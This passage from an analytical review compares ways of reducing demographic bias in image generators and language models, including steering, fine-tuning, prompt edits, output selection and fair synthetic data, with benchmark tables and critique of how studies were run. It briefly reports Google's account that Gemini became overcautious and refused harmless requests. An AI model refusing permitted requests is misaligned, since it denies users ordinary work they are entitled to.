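For gender, DiffLens and the fine-tuning of Shen and colleagues are effectively tied. Both produce a split of about 53:47, compared with 90:10 in the original model. For race, Latent Direction is slightly ahead of the fine-tuned model, while DiffLens is well behind. For age, the fine-tuned model is hardly better than the original. A steering method has the lowest FD in every column, but none is best on all three attributes.

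The age result is probably weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuned model has the same FID in the gender, age and race tests, which suggests that all three results came from one model. Its low scores for gender and race suggest that it was trained only on those two attributes. When Shen and colleagues did train a model for age, it came very close to its target. *LightFair*, which fine-tunes the text encoder, reduced the difference between the shares of younger and older people from 0.65 to 0.34.

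The comparison also gives steering an advantage, because Zaleska and colleagues chose a separate steering strength for each attribute and corrected one attribute at a time, while the fine-tuned model apparently corrected gender and race together.

They took the competitors' figures from the paper that introduced DiffLens and measured their own methods themselves. The DiffLens scores therefore come from its developers, and the two teams may have used slightly different settings.

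Zaleska and colleagues' attempt at fine-tuning barely helped. They generated pictures with prompts such as "a face of a young doctor", then trained selected layers to produce those pictures from "a face of a doctor". The table gives the results for cross-attention layers. Training self-attention layers instead lowered FD for gender to 0.463 but raised it for age to 0.770, above the unmodified model's score. The choice of layers made little difference in another test, where FD for gender was 0.515 with selected layers and 0.542 with random ones.

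Zaleska and colleagues' results may differ from those of Shen and colleagues because the two studies used different training objectives. Zaleska and colleagues used the ordinary objective for diffusion models, which measures how accurately the model estimates noise, not which groups appear in the finished pictures. Shen and colleagues counted the groups in each batch and trained the model to correct the difference from the target proportions. Results for "fine-tuning" therefore depend heavily on the training objective.

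Fine-tuning's effect on image quality is also uncertain. In this table, the fine-tuned model's FID is 34% higher than the original's. *LightFair* tested the same method with different prompts and reference photographs, and found that it raised FID by only 1% when correcting gender and lowered it slightly when correcting race. An automatic rating of visual appeal fell from 4.78 to 4.38, but thirty people who rated pictures on a five-point scale gave the fine-tuned model 3.6 for quality and the original 3.3.

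### TES and LightFair

Kim and colleagues' study of Text Embedding Steering (TES), which adjusts the text embedding during image generation, also compares the two approaches, although its wording makes this easy to miss. The literature review correctly lists LightFair as a training-based method, but the discussion of results groups LightFair with "existing training-free baselines".

The tests covered six professions (artist, CEO, doctor, nurse, taxi driver and teacher), with 100 pictures of each, repeated five times. The table shows the imbalance, the average difference between the shares of any two groups. For gender, an imbalance of 0.85 means a split of about 93:7.

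| Method | Kind | Gender, SD 2.1 | Race, SD 2.1 | Gender, SD 1.5 | Race, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | Post-hoc | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Projection of the embedding | Post-hoc | 0.43 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | Post-hoc | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Fair Diffusion | Post-hoc | – | – | 0.79 | 0.50 |
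| Distribution guidance | Post-hoc | – | – | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Fair Mapping | Trained add-on | – | – | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Shen and colleagues | Fine-tuning | – | – | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| LightFair | Fine-tuning | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| TES | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

TES has the lowest imbalance in every column. For gender, its lead over LightFair is modest in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the split is about 63:37 for TES and 67:33 for LightFair, and much larger in version 1.5. Among the other methods, the fine-tuned models generally do better than the post-hoc ones, so the ranking of the two approaches depends largely on whether TES is included.

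Part of TES's advantage comes from assigning half of each batch to each gender, which removes most of the variation due to chance. LightFair changes the model's tendencies, but the gender in each picture still depends on the random starting point. However, LightFair appears to have had the advantage of training on the six professions used in the tests.

Kim and colleagues write that they evaluated all the methods in the same way, but every result except their own matches the tables in *LightFair* to the last digit, including the spread across repeated runs. They probably copied these figures, so TES and LightFair may never have been tested side by side. When Kim and colleagues tested unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 themselves in a separate experiment, they got an imbalance of 0.82 instead of 0.85 and an FID of 247 instead of 259.

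The copying also makes the FD figures in the TES paper misleading. For gender, TES's FD (0.13) is half its imbalance (0.26), while the other methods' FDs in version 2.1 are about 60% to 66% of their imbalances (0.21 and 0.33 for LightFair). Kim and colleagues seem to have used a different formula for their own method. At LightFair's ratio, TES's FD would be about 0.17, still lower than LightFair's but by a smaller margin.

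LightFair follows prompts more closely than TES. In the gender test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 30.6 for the match between picture and prompt, compared with 28.7 for TES and 29.3 for the unmodified model. The difference in this score between men and women was 0.99 for LightFair, 1.88 for TES and 1.90 for the unmodified model. However, LightFair's training uses CLIP to bring prompts and pictures closer together, and the tests also use CLIP to score the match, so part of its improvement over the unmodified model may come from learning to produce pictures that get high CLIP scores.

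### New occupations and new wordings

Six professions are too few to show whether a correction works more generally. Shen and colleagues tested more broadly, using 50 occupations that they left out of training and 40 prompts with varied wording. The table gives results for correcting gender and race together, using the same measure of imbalance.

| Method | Gender, standard wording | Race, standard wording | Gender, varied wording | Race, varied wording |
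|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Projection of the embedding | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Fine-tuning performs far better than the best post-hoc method with the standard wording, but when the wording varies, its lead shrinks from 0.39 to 0.19 for gender and from 0.26 to 0.06 for race. Some of its lead with the standard wording therefore came from training on that wording.

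The post-hoc methods in this test were also weak baselines. The strongest for gender, Concept Algebra, removes a gender direction from the model's noise estimates. It scored 0.47 when correcting gender alone, compared with 0.23 for fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of adding "male" or "female" to each prompt at random. They object to Fair Diffusion because its lookup table has gaps, but that objection doesn't apply here because software can add a group term to any prompt about a person.

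Fu and colleagues make a similar omission in a checklist of method types, where they list "strong bias mitigation" as a strength of fine-tuning and embedding edits but not of prompt changes. Yet in their own experiment, prompts that named the group balanced gender better than their embedding method did. Instructions to be fair often work poorly, but that doesn't justify dismissing prompts that name a group.

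Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts for one person, but this also reduced gender imbalance in pictures of several people. Imbalance across all the faces fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when the prompt asked for two people, and from 0.42 to 0.16 when it asked for three. For two people, LightFair reduced imbalance from 0.35 to 0.13 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.54 in version 2.1.

### Whether correcting one bias raises another

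In Shen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning for race alone reduced racial imbalance from 0.42 to 0.12, but gender imbalance rose from 0.67 to 0.74. This increase is small compared with the variation between occupations, so it may be partly chance. Correcting race with projection raised gender imbalance more, to 0.84.

Fine-tuning for gender alone left racial imbalance nearly unchanged, at 0.44. Training for both attributes together reduced imbalance more than training for either alone, to 0.16 for gender and 0.09 for race. Targeting both may have prevented the model from correcting one at the expense of the other. But the share of old people then fell, as the earlier age experiment showed, so training still had a side effect on an attribute it did not target.

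Developers can also correct attributes separately and combine the corrections. *LightFair* trained separate add-ons for gender and race, then combined them. The average difference in share across the six combinations of gender and race fell from 0.29 to 0.14 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.32 to 0.23 in version 2.1.

Combining different methods is less predictable. In *LightFair*'s tests, Unified Concept Editing had a gender imbalance of 0.78, and adding LightFair reduced it to 0.31. LightFair alone reached 0.30, so the edit contributed nothing. Combining LightFair with Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning gave 0.23, better than either method alone.

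### The same method in different hands

Several methods appear in more than one comparison, so we can check how stable their results are. The table shows gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column shows the FD scores from Zaleska and colleagues' table, converted to the same scale.

| Method | Shen and colleagues | *LightFair* | Zaleska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
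| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.59 | 0.78 | – |
| Fairness instruction in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.46 | – |
| Distribution guidance | – | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The same fine-tuning method leaves a split of about 54:46 in one study and 69:31 in another, a much larger difference than the gap between the best steering method and the best fine-tuned model in Zaleska and colleagues' table. Distribution guidance gives equally inconsistent results for race. It barely reduced FD in that table, but cut racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.34 in *LightFair*.

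Results for Unified Concept Editing vary even more. Its developers reported that it reduced gender imbalance from 0.67 to 0.22, but Shen and colleagues found only a small improvement, and *LightFair* reports that it made Stable Diffusion more skewed. The results may depend on which occupations a team lists and how carefully it tunes the edits.

Results for Fair Diffusion also differ between studies. Its developers reported nearly equal median shares of men and women, but the *LightFair* tests found an imbalance of 0.79, slightly worse than the original model's. *LightFair* suggests this may be because the method overcorrects and favours the other group, as it did for pilots in the EquiSteer study.

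These results can differ without anyone having reported false ones, because the teams used different occupations, sentence templates and numbers of pictures. Sampling accounts for a little of the variation, since even a perfectly balanced random process would have an average imbalance of about 0.10 with 60 pictures per occupation and 0.04 with 500. Researchers also know how to tune their own methods and have less reason to tune a competitor's as carefully. *LightFair* reports using recreated versions of some methods because their developers had not published the code.

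Automatic classifiers add another uncertainty. The tests of TES and of Zaleska and colleagues' steering both use a classifier called FairFace to count how often each group appears. Shen and colleagues took the useful precaution of training a separate classifier for their final measurements, but its labels still did not always match people's. Kim and colleagues exclude pictures in which the software detects no face, so a picture whose face was completely spoiled by the correction would not count towards their fairness scores.

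Human judgements could provide an independent check, but few exist. In *LightFair*'s survey of thirty people, LightFair scored 4.3 out of 5 for perceived fairness, Fair Mapping 3.8, distribution guidance 3.5, the fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues 3.2 and the original model 1.9. This order differs from the measured one, in which Shen and colleagues' model was more balanced than Fair Mapping. Participants also agreed little with one another, with a kappa of 0.16 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement).

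Most of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1, which date from 2022. Many newer image models replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. In a small test on such a model, LightFair reduced gender imbalance only from 0.33 to 0.29. The original model was less skewed than Stable Diffusion, but the proportional reduction was also much smaller.

Steering has somewhat better evidence on newer models. EquiSteer reduced the gender gap by about 80% in SANA, a transformer model. Zaleska and colleagues tried their method on FLUX, also a transformer, where 61% of the people in the original pictures were women. Steering towards women raised this share to 98%, and steering towards men raised the men's share from 39% to 95%. If software chose between the two directions at random, about 52% of the people would be women. Zaleska and colleagues did not report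 a comparison with fine-tuning on FLUX, so these results do not show which approach works better there.

### Language models

Comparing results for language models is harder because researchers often use different measures even when they use the same test. COFT, FairSteer and C2PO have all produced results on BBQ, the set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, with versions of Llama 2 that have 13 billion parameters:

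| Method | Kind | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COFT | Changes word probabilities | Biased decisions | 27% before, 14% after |
| FairSteer | Steers activations | Correct answers | 48.6% before, 74.0% after |
| C2PO | Preference tuning | Correct answers to ambiguous questions | 97.5% after |

C2PO's apparently leading score of 97.5% covers only ambiguous questions, for which the correct answer is always "not enough information", so a model that always gave this answer would score 100%. FairSteer's result includes questions with a definite answer, which such a model would get wrong. COFT's figure counts biased decisions, so it leaves out wrong answers that aren't biased.

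FairSteer and C2PO also had the advantage of learning from BBQ questions, and both did worse on some unfamiliar tests. To rank the three methods fairly, researchers would need to test them on the same version of the model, with the same unfamiliar questions and scoring rule.

The hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks offer a clearer comparison, but only between two post-hoc methods, fairness instructions and edits to the model's activations. They do not show whether further training would have worked as well as the edits. Gao and colleagues' audit at least shows that ordinary instruction training does not guarantee equal treatment.

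### What the theory of classifiers adds

Researchers have studied this question for longer in classifiers, which make decisions such as whether to approve a loan. For classifiers, *post-processing* means correcting a trained classifier's decisions, and *in-processing* means making fairness part of the training.

Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proved that post-processing can lose more accuracy than necessary to reach a given level of fairness. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, point out that this result assumes the post-processor has access only to the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. If it can also use the underlying scores, it can do much better.

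An example adapted from Alabdulmohsin and Lucic makes the difference clear. Suppose 120 people apply for a loan, and the bank wants equal approval rates for groups A and B:

- Sixty weak applicants, thirty from each group, would not repay.
- Forty middling applicants, all from group A, have a 50% chance of repaying.
- Twenty strong applicants, all from group B, would repay.

The bank approves the twenty strong applicants, who make up 40% of the fifty people in group B. Group A has seventy people, so equal approval rates require 28 approvals there. If the software has access to the scores, it approves 28 of the forty middling applicants at random. This doesn't reduce accuracy on average, because approving someone with a 50% chance of repaying is as likely to be a mistake as rejecting them.

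Now suppose the software receives only the decisions of a classifier that rejected all the middling applicants. The classifier rejected everyone in group A, so the software has to pick 28 of those 70 people at random to approve. On average, 12 of them will be weak applicants who do not repay. Rejecting more people from group B instead would cause even more errors, so without the scores the software makes at least 12 extra mistakes on average.

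The example also shows why the correction has to be partly random. A fixed cutoff would approve either all forty middling applicants or none of them, so group A's approval rate would be 57% or 0%. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic's algorithm therefore learns a separate cutoff for each group and decides randomly when a score is near it. They prove that its accuracy approaches the best possible for any equally fair classifier if the scores approach the true probabilities and there is enough data.

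The fairness guarantee is loose in practice. With 10,000 examples and two groups, it allows a gap in approval rates of nearly 40 percentage points at 95% confidence. The experiments are more informative. On standard data sets, the algorithm outperformed earlier post-processing methods and did about as well as an in-processing method that retrains the classifier repeatedly.

Cruz and Hardt (2024) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They ran thousands of evaluations on tabular data, such as income and employment records, and found that post-processing matched or beat the other methods they could test. They argue that earlier comparisons were often misleading because the methods started from different underlying models or had to meet different fairness limits. Comparisons of image generators have much the same problem.

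The proof by Woodworth and colleagues and the experiments by Cruz and Hardt do not transfer directly to generators, because both concern accuracy, which requires a correct answer for each person. A loan applicant either repays or does not, but a prompt for "a doctor" has no correct gender. Generators also have no single score that summarises everything relevant to the choice, and a user with black-box access sees only finished outputs.

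Selecting among a generative model's outputs is the closest equivalent to post-processing a classifier. If the only goal is a target share for each group, selection can meet a target that training only approximates. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to make half of its biographies about women, the share reached only about 36%. Selecting from the original model's outputs could reach exactly 50% if the classifier used to identify gender labelled them correctly, but it would require generating about seven biographies for every one returned.

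## What can a balanced output still get wrong?

Selecting among outputs can match a target exactly, but only according to the attribute classifier and only for the groups someone chose to count. A set of pictures with an FD of zero can still contain too few women or show the wrong people in a historical scene. Debiasing during training avoids few of these problems because it usually relies on the same labels and targets.

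### Mistakes by the classifier

Suppose a classifier recognises 85% of the women in a model's pictures and mislabels 5% of the men as women. If it labels half of the pictures as women, the true share of women, w, satisfies

0.85w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.50

so w = 0.45/0.80 ≈ 0.56. The model draws 56% women, although the measured FD is zero.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* reports how large such errors are in practice, using about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators, labelled by paid workers. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2. A classifier with an accuracy of about 97% estimated the share at 61.0%, and another with an accuracy of 86% estimated it at 53.2%, which would look nearly balanced. Correcting the two estimates with the formula above, using each classifier's own error rates, gave 63.8% and 63.6%.

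A classifier's rare mistakes can distort the measured balance when one group is much larger than the other. CLIP correctly labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men, yet it labelled 20.3% of the images from one Stable Diffusion prompt as women when the true share was 18.6%. There were so many more men that those mislabelled as women outnumbered the women mislabelled as men. Some published fairness gains are smaller than such errors. The paper cites relative improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%, while the classifiers' estimates of the share of women or of black-haired people in the face generators' output were off by 5% to 17% of the true value.

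The formula stops working once the same classifier has selected the pictures. Suppose that 200 of a model's 1,000 pictures of doctors show women, and the classifier has the error rates from the first example:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Men | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

About 81.0% of the pictures labelled "woman" show women, as do 3.8% of those labelled "man". A set with equal numbers of each label therefore contains

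0.5 × 0.810 + 0.5 × 0.038 ≈ 0.42

or 42% women. A measured share of 50% means 56% women if nobody has filtered the model's outputs, but 42% after selection, because selection favours pictures labelled "woman" and many of those show men.

Jiang and colleagues propose a correction for selection. It uses a table of how often each label is right to choose *proxy targets*, which are the shares of labels that should produce the desired shares of people. Here the proxy target u for the label "woman" satisfies

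0.810u + 0.038(1 − u) = 0.50

which gives u ≈ 0.60. If the coupon collector aims for 60% of pictures labelled "woman", half of the people it returns will be women on average.

This fails if no mix of labels can produce the target. Suppose only 1% of the doctors the model generated were women. In 10,000 pictures, the classifier would correctly label 85 women and mislabel 495 men as women. Even a set made up entirely of pictures labelled "woman" would be only about 15% women, so equal shares would be impossible. In such cases, Jiang and colleagues' method uses the closest distribution it can achieve.

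The table also depends on the model's true source rates, which the coupon collector doesn't otherwise require. If the software kept the 60% proxy target for a prompt that produced 5% women instead of 20%, only about 29% of the selected set would be women. A user can estimate each prompt's source rates with the first formula and make a new table, but any error in the estimates carries over into the result.

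Debiasing during training doesn't avoid classifier error, and Shen and colleagues' main network learned to generate some people whose gender the classifier and human viewers labelled differently. Error rates measured on ordinary photographs would not apply to such images, so neither correction would be reliable. People would have to label a sample of the new outputs.

### People whom the labels leave out

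A generated image of a doctor doesn't show a real person who could be asked how they identify. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) stress that their race and gender labels describe traits visible in a picture, not how a person identifies. They use FairFace, which has two genders and seven racial groups.

Many tests also require every image to fit one of a fixed set of groups. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 had to assign each headshot to one of 16 groups, so it had to count an androgynous person as male or female, and someone of mixed Black and Asian ancestry as a member of a single racial group. A generative model could therefore leave out non-binary people and people of mixed ancestry and still get a perfect score. Neither these groups nor FairFace's include a category for Indigenous people. Religion and sexual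 orientation seldom show in a face, so a classifier cannot count them.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* notes that classifiers also learn the assumptions of the people who labelled their training photographs. If those people tended to label anyone with short hair as a man, a classifier may do the same, and a generative model corrected using that classifier could meet its target for women by producing people with long hair.

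Debiasing during training misses the same problems when its loss uses the same categories. Choi and colleagues' reweighting is a partial exception because it needs no group labels. A reference set that included non-binary people could in principle make them more common in the output, but someone would have to assemble that set, and the biased set would need to include them too.

### Historical facts

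In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) acknowledged that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". MobileSyrup (2024) reported examples that included racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white Founding Fathers of the United States.

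According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, Raghavan said Google had tried to make Gemini show a wide range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google announced the feature's return in August 2024 with a new image model, Imagen 3. NBC Los Angeles quoted a product director who cited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and tests for vulnerabilities, but the quoted remarks do not explain how the new system recognises a prompt that calls for particular people.

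Wan and colleagues measured the same problem more systematically. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, each pairing a historical event with a type of participant, such as the delegates to a conference. GPT-4o used passages from Wikipedia to label which racial or gender groups took part and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers then asked image models to draw the participants, with and without an instruction to show diversity, and used FairFace to label the faces. The table gives DALL-E 3's results for race. The first column of figures is the share of the seven racial groups that a picture correctly included or left out. The second is how many more groups the pictures showed, on average, than is historically accurate.

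| Prompt | Groups correct | Extra groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The instruction made the pictures less accurate, but those from the plain prompt were also far from accurate. Some of the extra groups may be classifier mistakes, since FairFace is more likely to detect a group that isn't there when a picture has many faces.

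The results for gender are less reliable. All four of DALL-E 3's scores with one diversity instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's, which suggests a copying error. With the other instruction, the share of gender groups that DALL-E 3 got right fell from 78.4% to 69.7%.

The last two rows of the table show Wan and colleagues' remedy, *Fact-Augmented Intervention*. Before DALL-E 3 generates the image, a language model adds information to the prompt about who took part in the event. Step-by-step reasoning alone was less dependable. In some cases the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then followed the diversity instruction and planned how to include women anyway.

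Retrieving facts worked best, but the test favours this method because it searched Wikipedia in the same way as Wan and colleagues had when they compiled the correct answers. The method also needs an image model that can follow long prompts, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 could not produce meaningful pictures from them.

Debiasing during training would not by itself prevent these errors. A model fine-tuned to draw equal shares of men and women for every prompt would also put women among the delegates to an all-male conference. Either kind of method has to detect when the target should not apply. A check for named groups, such as EquiSteer's gate, handles "a male nurse" but can miss "a German soldier in 1943", which implies a group without naming one.

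### Other features that change with the group

When a correction changes a person's race or gender, it may also change their clothes, age or surroundings. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning for gender and race made old people rarer. Some corrections that Park and colleagues examined gave men of certain races poorer houses.

Park and colleagues' pixel comparison of backgrounds also included a model fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method. For gender, it scored 19.3 dB, better than Unified Concept Editing but about 10 dB below Entanglement-Free Attention, so its squared error was about ten times as large as Entanglement-Free Attention's. For race, it scored only 16.5 dB.

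The corrections also changed pictures that had no people in them. Park and colleagues generated pictures from about 15,000 captions of scenes without people and used FID to measure how much each corrected model's pictures differed from the original model's. After correction for gender, the FID was 1.9 for fine-tuning, 11.7 for Unified Concept Editing and 0.2 for Entanglement-Free Attention. Training therefore has side effects too, but some post-hoc methods have larger ones.

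These measures do not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Replacing a brick house with a different brick house could lower the pixel score as much as replacing it with a shack. Finding out whether one group gets worse houses requires labelling the houses and comparing the labels across groups.

The objects in a prompt can also affect the gender of the person generated. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen) studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the embeddings of Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder, "pink" was close to pictures of women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to pictures of men. A system that checks only the occupation would miss these associations.

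They generated 200 pictures for each of 36 occupations, with and without an added item. The corrections they tested included distribution guidance and SelfDisc, which pushes the model's activations in a learned direction. The table gives FD for the plain prompt, then with the item. Their version of FD appears to run from 0 to 1.

| Occupation | Unmodified | SelfDisc | Distribution guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
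| Assistant | 0.26 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.37 | 0.35 → 0.55 |
| CEO | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.17 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.09 → 0.42 | 0.86 → 0.93 |
| Nurse | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Secretary | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 0.52 → 0.78 |
| Average of all occupations | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.73 |

Distribution guidance balanced CEOs almost perfectly with the plain prompt but failed when an item was added to it. Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail on such prompts, but the averages support this only weakly, because both methods also did badly on most plain prompts. Adding an item also did not always increase the skew, since the unmodified model drew nurses and mechanics more evenly when the prompt included an item.

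A third method, FairQueue, kept FD at 0.04 with the added items, but its pictures matched the prompts poorly, scoring 0.45 compared with the unmodified model's 0.63. Li and colleagues' own method removes the gender component from the words for the item, then adds some back during denoising to counter whichever gender the picture leans towards. It also reached an FD of 0.04, and its prompt-match score was 0.62.

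They did not test any fine-tuned models, but Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model became less balanced when prompts were more varied than its training prompts, so it would probably have trouble with pink hats too.

### Missing combinations and differences within groups

A set of 100 pictures can have equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of Black and White people, yet contain no Black women:

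| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Men | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Fairness discrepancy (FD) can be zero for both gender and race even when the output contains no Black women. With only two genders and two racial groups, equal totals mean that White men must be missing too. With more racial groups, Black women can be the only combination missing. For example, if each of four racial groups has 25 pictures, all 25 Black people could be men while the other three groups together include 50 women and 25 men.

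Park and colleagues directly measured how evenly pictures were spread across eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups. In the unmodified model, the imbalance was equivalent to one combination making up about 62% of the pictures for an occupation, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Fine-tuning for gender and race together reduced this to about 34%, and Unified Concept Editing reduced it to about 27%. Entanglement-Free Attention came within about three percentage points of equal shares.

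Training can therefore correct combinations, but only if developers include them in the target, and the same is true of post-hoc methods. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. Two genders, three age groups and FairFace's seven racial groups make 42, so a balanced set of 50 pictures would have about one of each.

Even perfectly balancing the combinations doesn't change how the model portrays each one. Selecting among outputs keeps the original distribution within every group, so if a model draws all its female doctors as smiling 25-year-olds, the selected ones will look that way too.

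Image quality can also differ between groups. Li and colleagues found that the prompt about the assistant in a pink hat produced worse pictures of men than of women. They attribute this to a conflict between the correction and what the model has learned. A developer can look for such differences by measuring quality and variety separately for each group, as Vérine and colleagues did.

Training could correct how a model portrays people within a group, because it can change the images themselves as well as how often each group appears. Developers would have to add that aim to the loss or collect more varied examples, since training for equal shares alone does not push the model to draw women doctors of different ages.

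### Fair data and unfair classifiers

Suppose a bank publishes artificial customer records with the gender column filled in at random, so that gender has no connection with income. A classifier trained on these records can still learn to predict income from occupation. Because men and women often have different occupations in the real world, the classifier may still favour men when the bank uses it on real customers. Deleting the gender column has the same weakness, much as linear erasure can leave information about gender in a model's activations.

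van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, therefore define artificial data as fair if the best possible classifier trained on them would be fair to real people. Their method starts from a *causal graph*, which shows which columns influence which others. Suppose gender influences occupation, and that gender, occupation and education all influence income. DECAF trains a separate small network for each column, which sees only the columns that directly influence it. It then generates each artificial person in causal order, with income last.

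To remove an influence, DECAF replaces one of a network's inputs. If the income network receives a random gender instead of the person's own, gender no longer has a direct effect on income. The person's recorded gender stays the same, and the networks need no retraining. Which links to cut depends on the definition of fairness:

- To prevent direct discrimination, DECAF cuts the link from gender to income.
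- To give men and women equal rates of favourable predictions, it also cuts the link from occupation to income, because occupation depends on gender.
- If someone decides that occupation is a legitimate reason for a difference in income, DECAF can leave that link in place.

van Breugel and colleagues tested this on the Adult data set of American census records. They trained classifiers on each artificial data set to predict which real people earned more than $50,000. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted a high income. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so guessing scores 0.5.

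| Training data | Gap in percentage points | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 18.0 | 0.81 |
| FairGAN, a generator trained for fairness | 9.7 | 0.77 |
| DECAF, no links cut | 19.8 | 0.78 |
| DECAF, direct link cut | 5.4 | 0.77 |
| DECAF, legitimate influences kept | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| DECAF, equal rates | 0.1 | 0.67 |

FairGAN shows that training a generator for fairness doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. DECAF left a smaller fairness gap with similar accuracy, but it can't correct a generator that is already trained. It needs a causal graph from the start of training, after which users can change the definition of fairness without retraining.

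DECAF's guarantee depends on that graph. If education also differs between men and women but the graph omits this, DECAF will keep the link from education to income, and the classifier can use education to reproduce part of the gap. For the first two definitions, the graph mainly has to show correctly which columns are related to gender. An algorithm can estimate the graph from the data, as in van Breugel and colleagues' experiments, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The guarantee also assumes that no important cause is missing from the data and that the classifier's future users resemble the people in the original records.

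Later results show that the gap can remain large in practice. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applied DECAF's cuts to nine generators. On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, even the strictest cut left average gaps of 14 to 17 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 without it. On Adult, it reduced the gap for diffusion generators from 15.9 points to 2.5, but their AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.49. A classifier with an AUC that low does no better than guessing, and it treats men and women alike because it has learned nothing useful.

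Golob and colleagues also compared cutting links with correcting the downstream classifier. The strictest cut left a smaller gap than the best classifier correction on Adult (0.6 points against 1.5) but a much larger one on COMPAS (14.8 against 2.3). None of the classifiers was much more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome, so we can learn little from these results about which approach is better for a useful classifier.

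The main argument in DECAF for correcting the data is that the correction stays in the published records, while whoever trains a classifier can leave out a correction to the classifier. But correcting the data protects only the outcome for which the links were cut. In the bank's records, gender still influences occupation, so a classifier trained on them to recommend jobs could send men and women into different ones. DECAF also can't guarantee equality of opportunity, which requires a classifier to recognise qualified people equally often in every group, because this depends on the classifier's mistakes as well as the data. The method would be harder to extend to pictures, because skin colour is spread across many pixels instead of sitting in a single column that can be disconnected.

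## What does it take to deploy each method?

The choice of method often depends more on who controls the model than on how well the method balances the outputs. A customer of a commercial service can change prompts and select among outputs. A company that has the weights can use any method in the table except the last, which also requires control of the original training.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra computation per output | Work when the model is updated | Who can switch it off |
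|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group terms added to prompts | Prompts | A list of groups, or a language model that finds what a prompt leaves open | Almost none, or one short call to a language model | Test whether the new model obeys | Whoever runs the software that edits the prompts |
| Selection among outputs | Prompts and outputs | An attribute classifier | For equal shares, 1.5 extra outputs if women make up 20%, or 4 if they make up 10% | Recheck the classifier and the number of queries | Whoever runs the selection software |
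| Edited embeddings | A model that accepts altered embeddings | Labelled prompts and some tuning | Very little | Refit if the text encoder changes | Anyone who runs the model |
| Steering an image model | Activations or denoising steps | Anything from a written prompt to a trained helper network | From almost none to 30–40 times ordinary generation | Refit or retune | Anyone who runs the model |
| Changing word probabilities | The probability of every possible next word | A bias-inducing prompt, or word lists and calibration texts | About 7% to 11% more time | Retune or recalibrate | Anyone who runs the model |
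| Weights edited by a formula | Weights | Lists of concepts and repeated test pictures | None | Repeat the edit | Anyone who has the original weights |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and processors | From under an hour to several days of training | Almost none | Train again | Anyone, if the change is a separate file; otherwise only someone with the original weights or the means to retrain |
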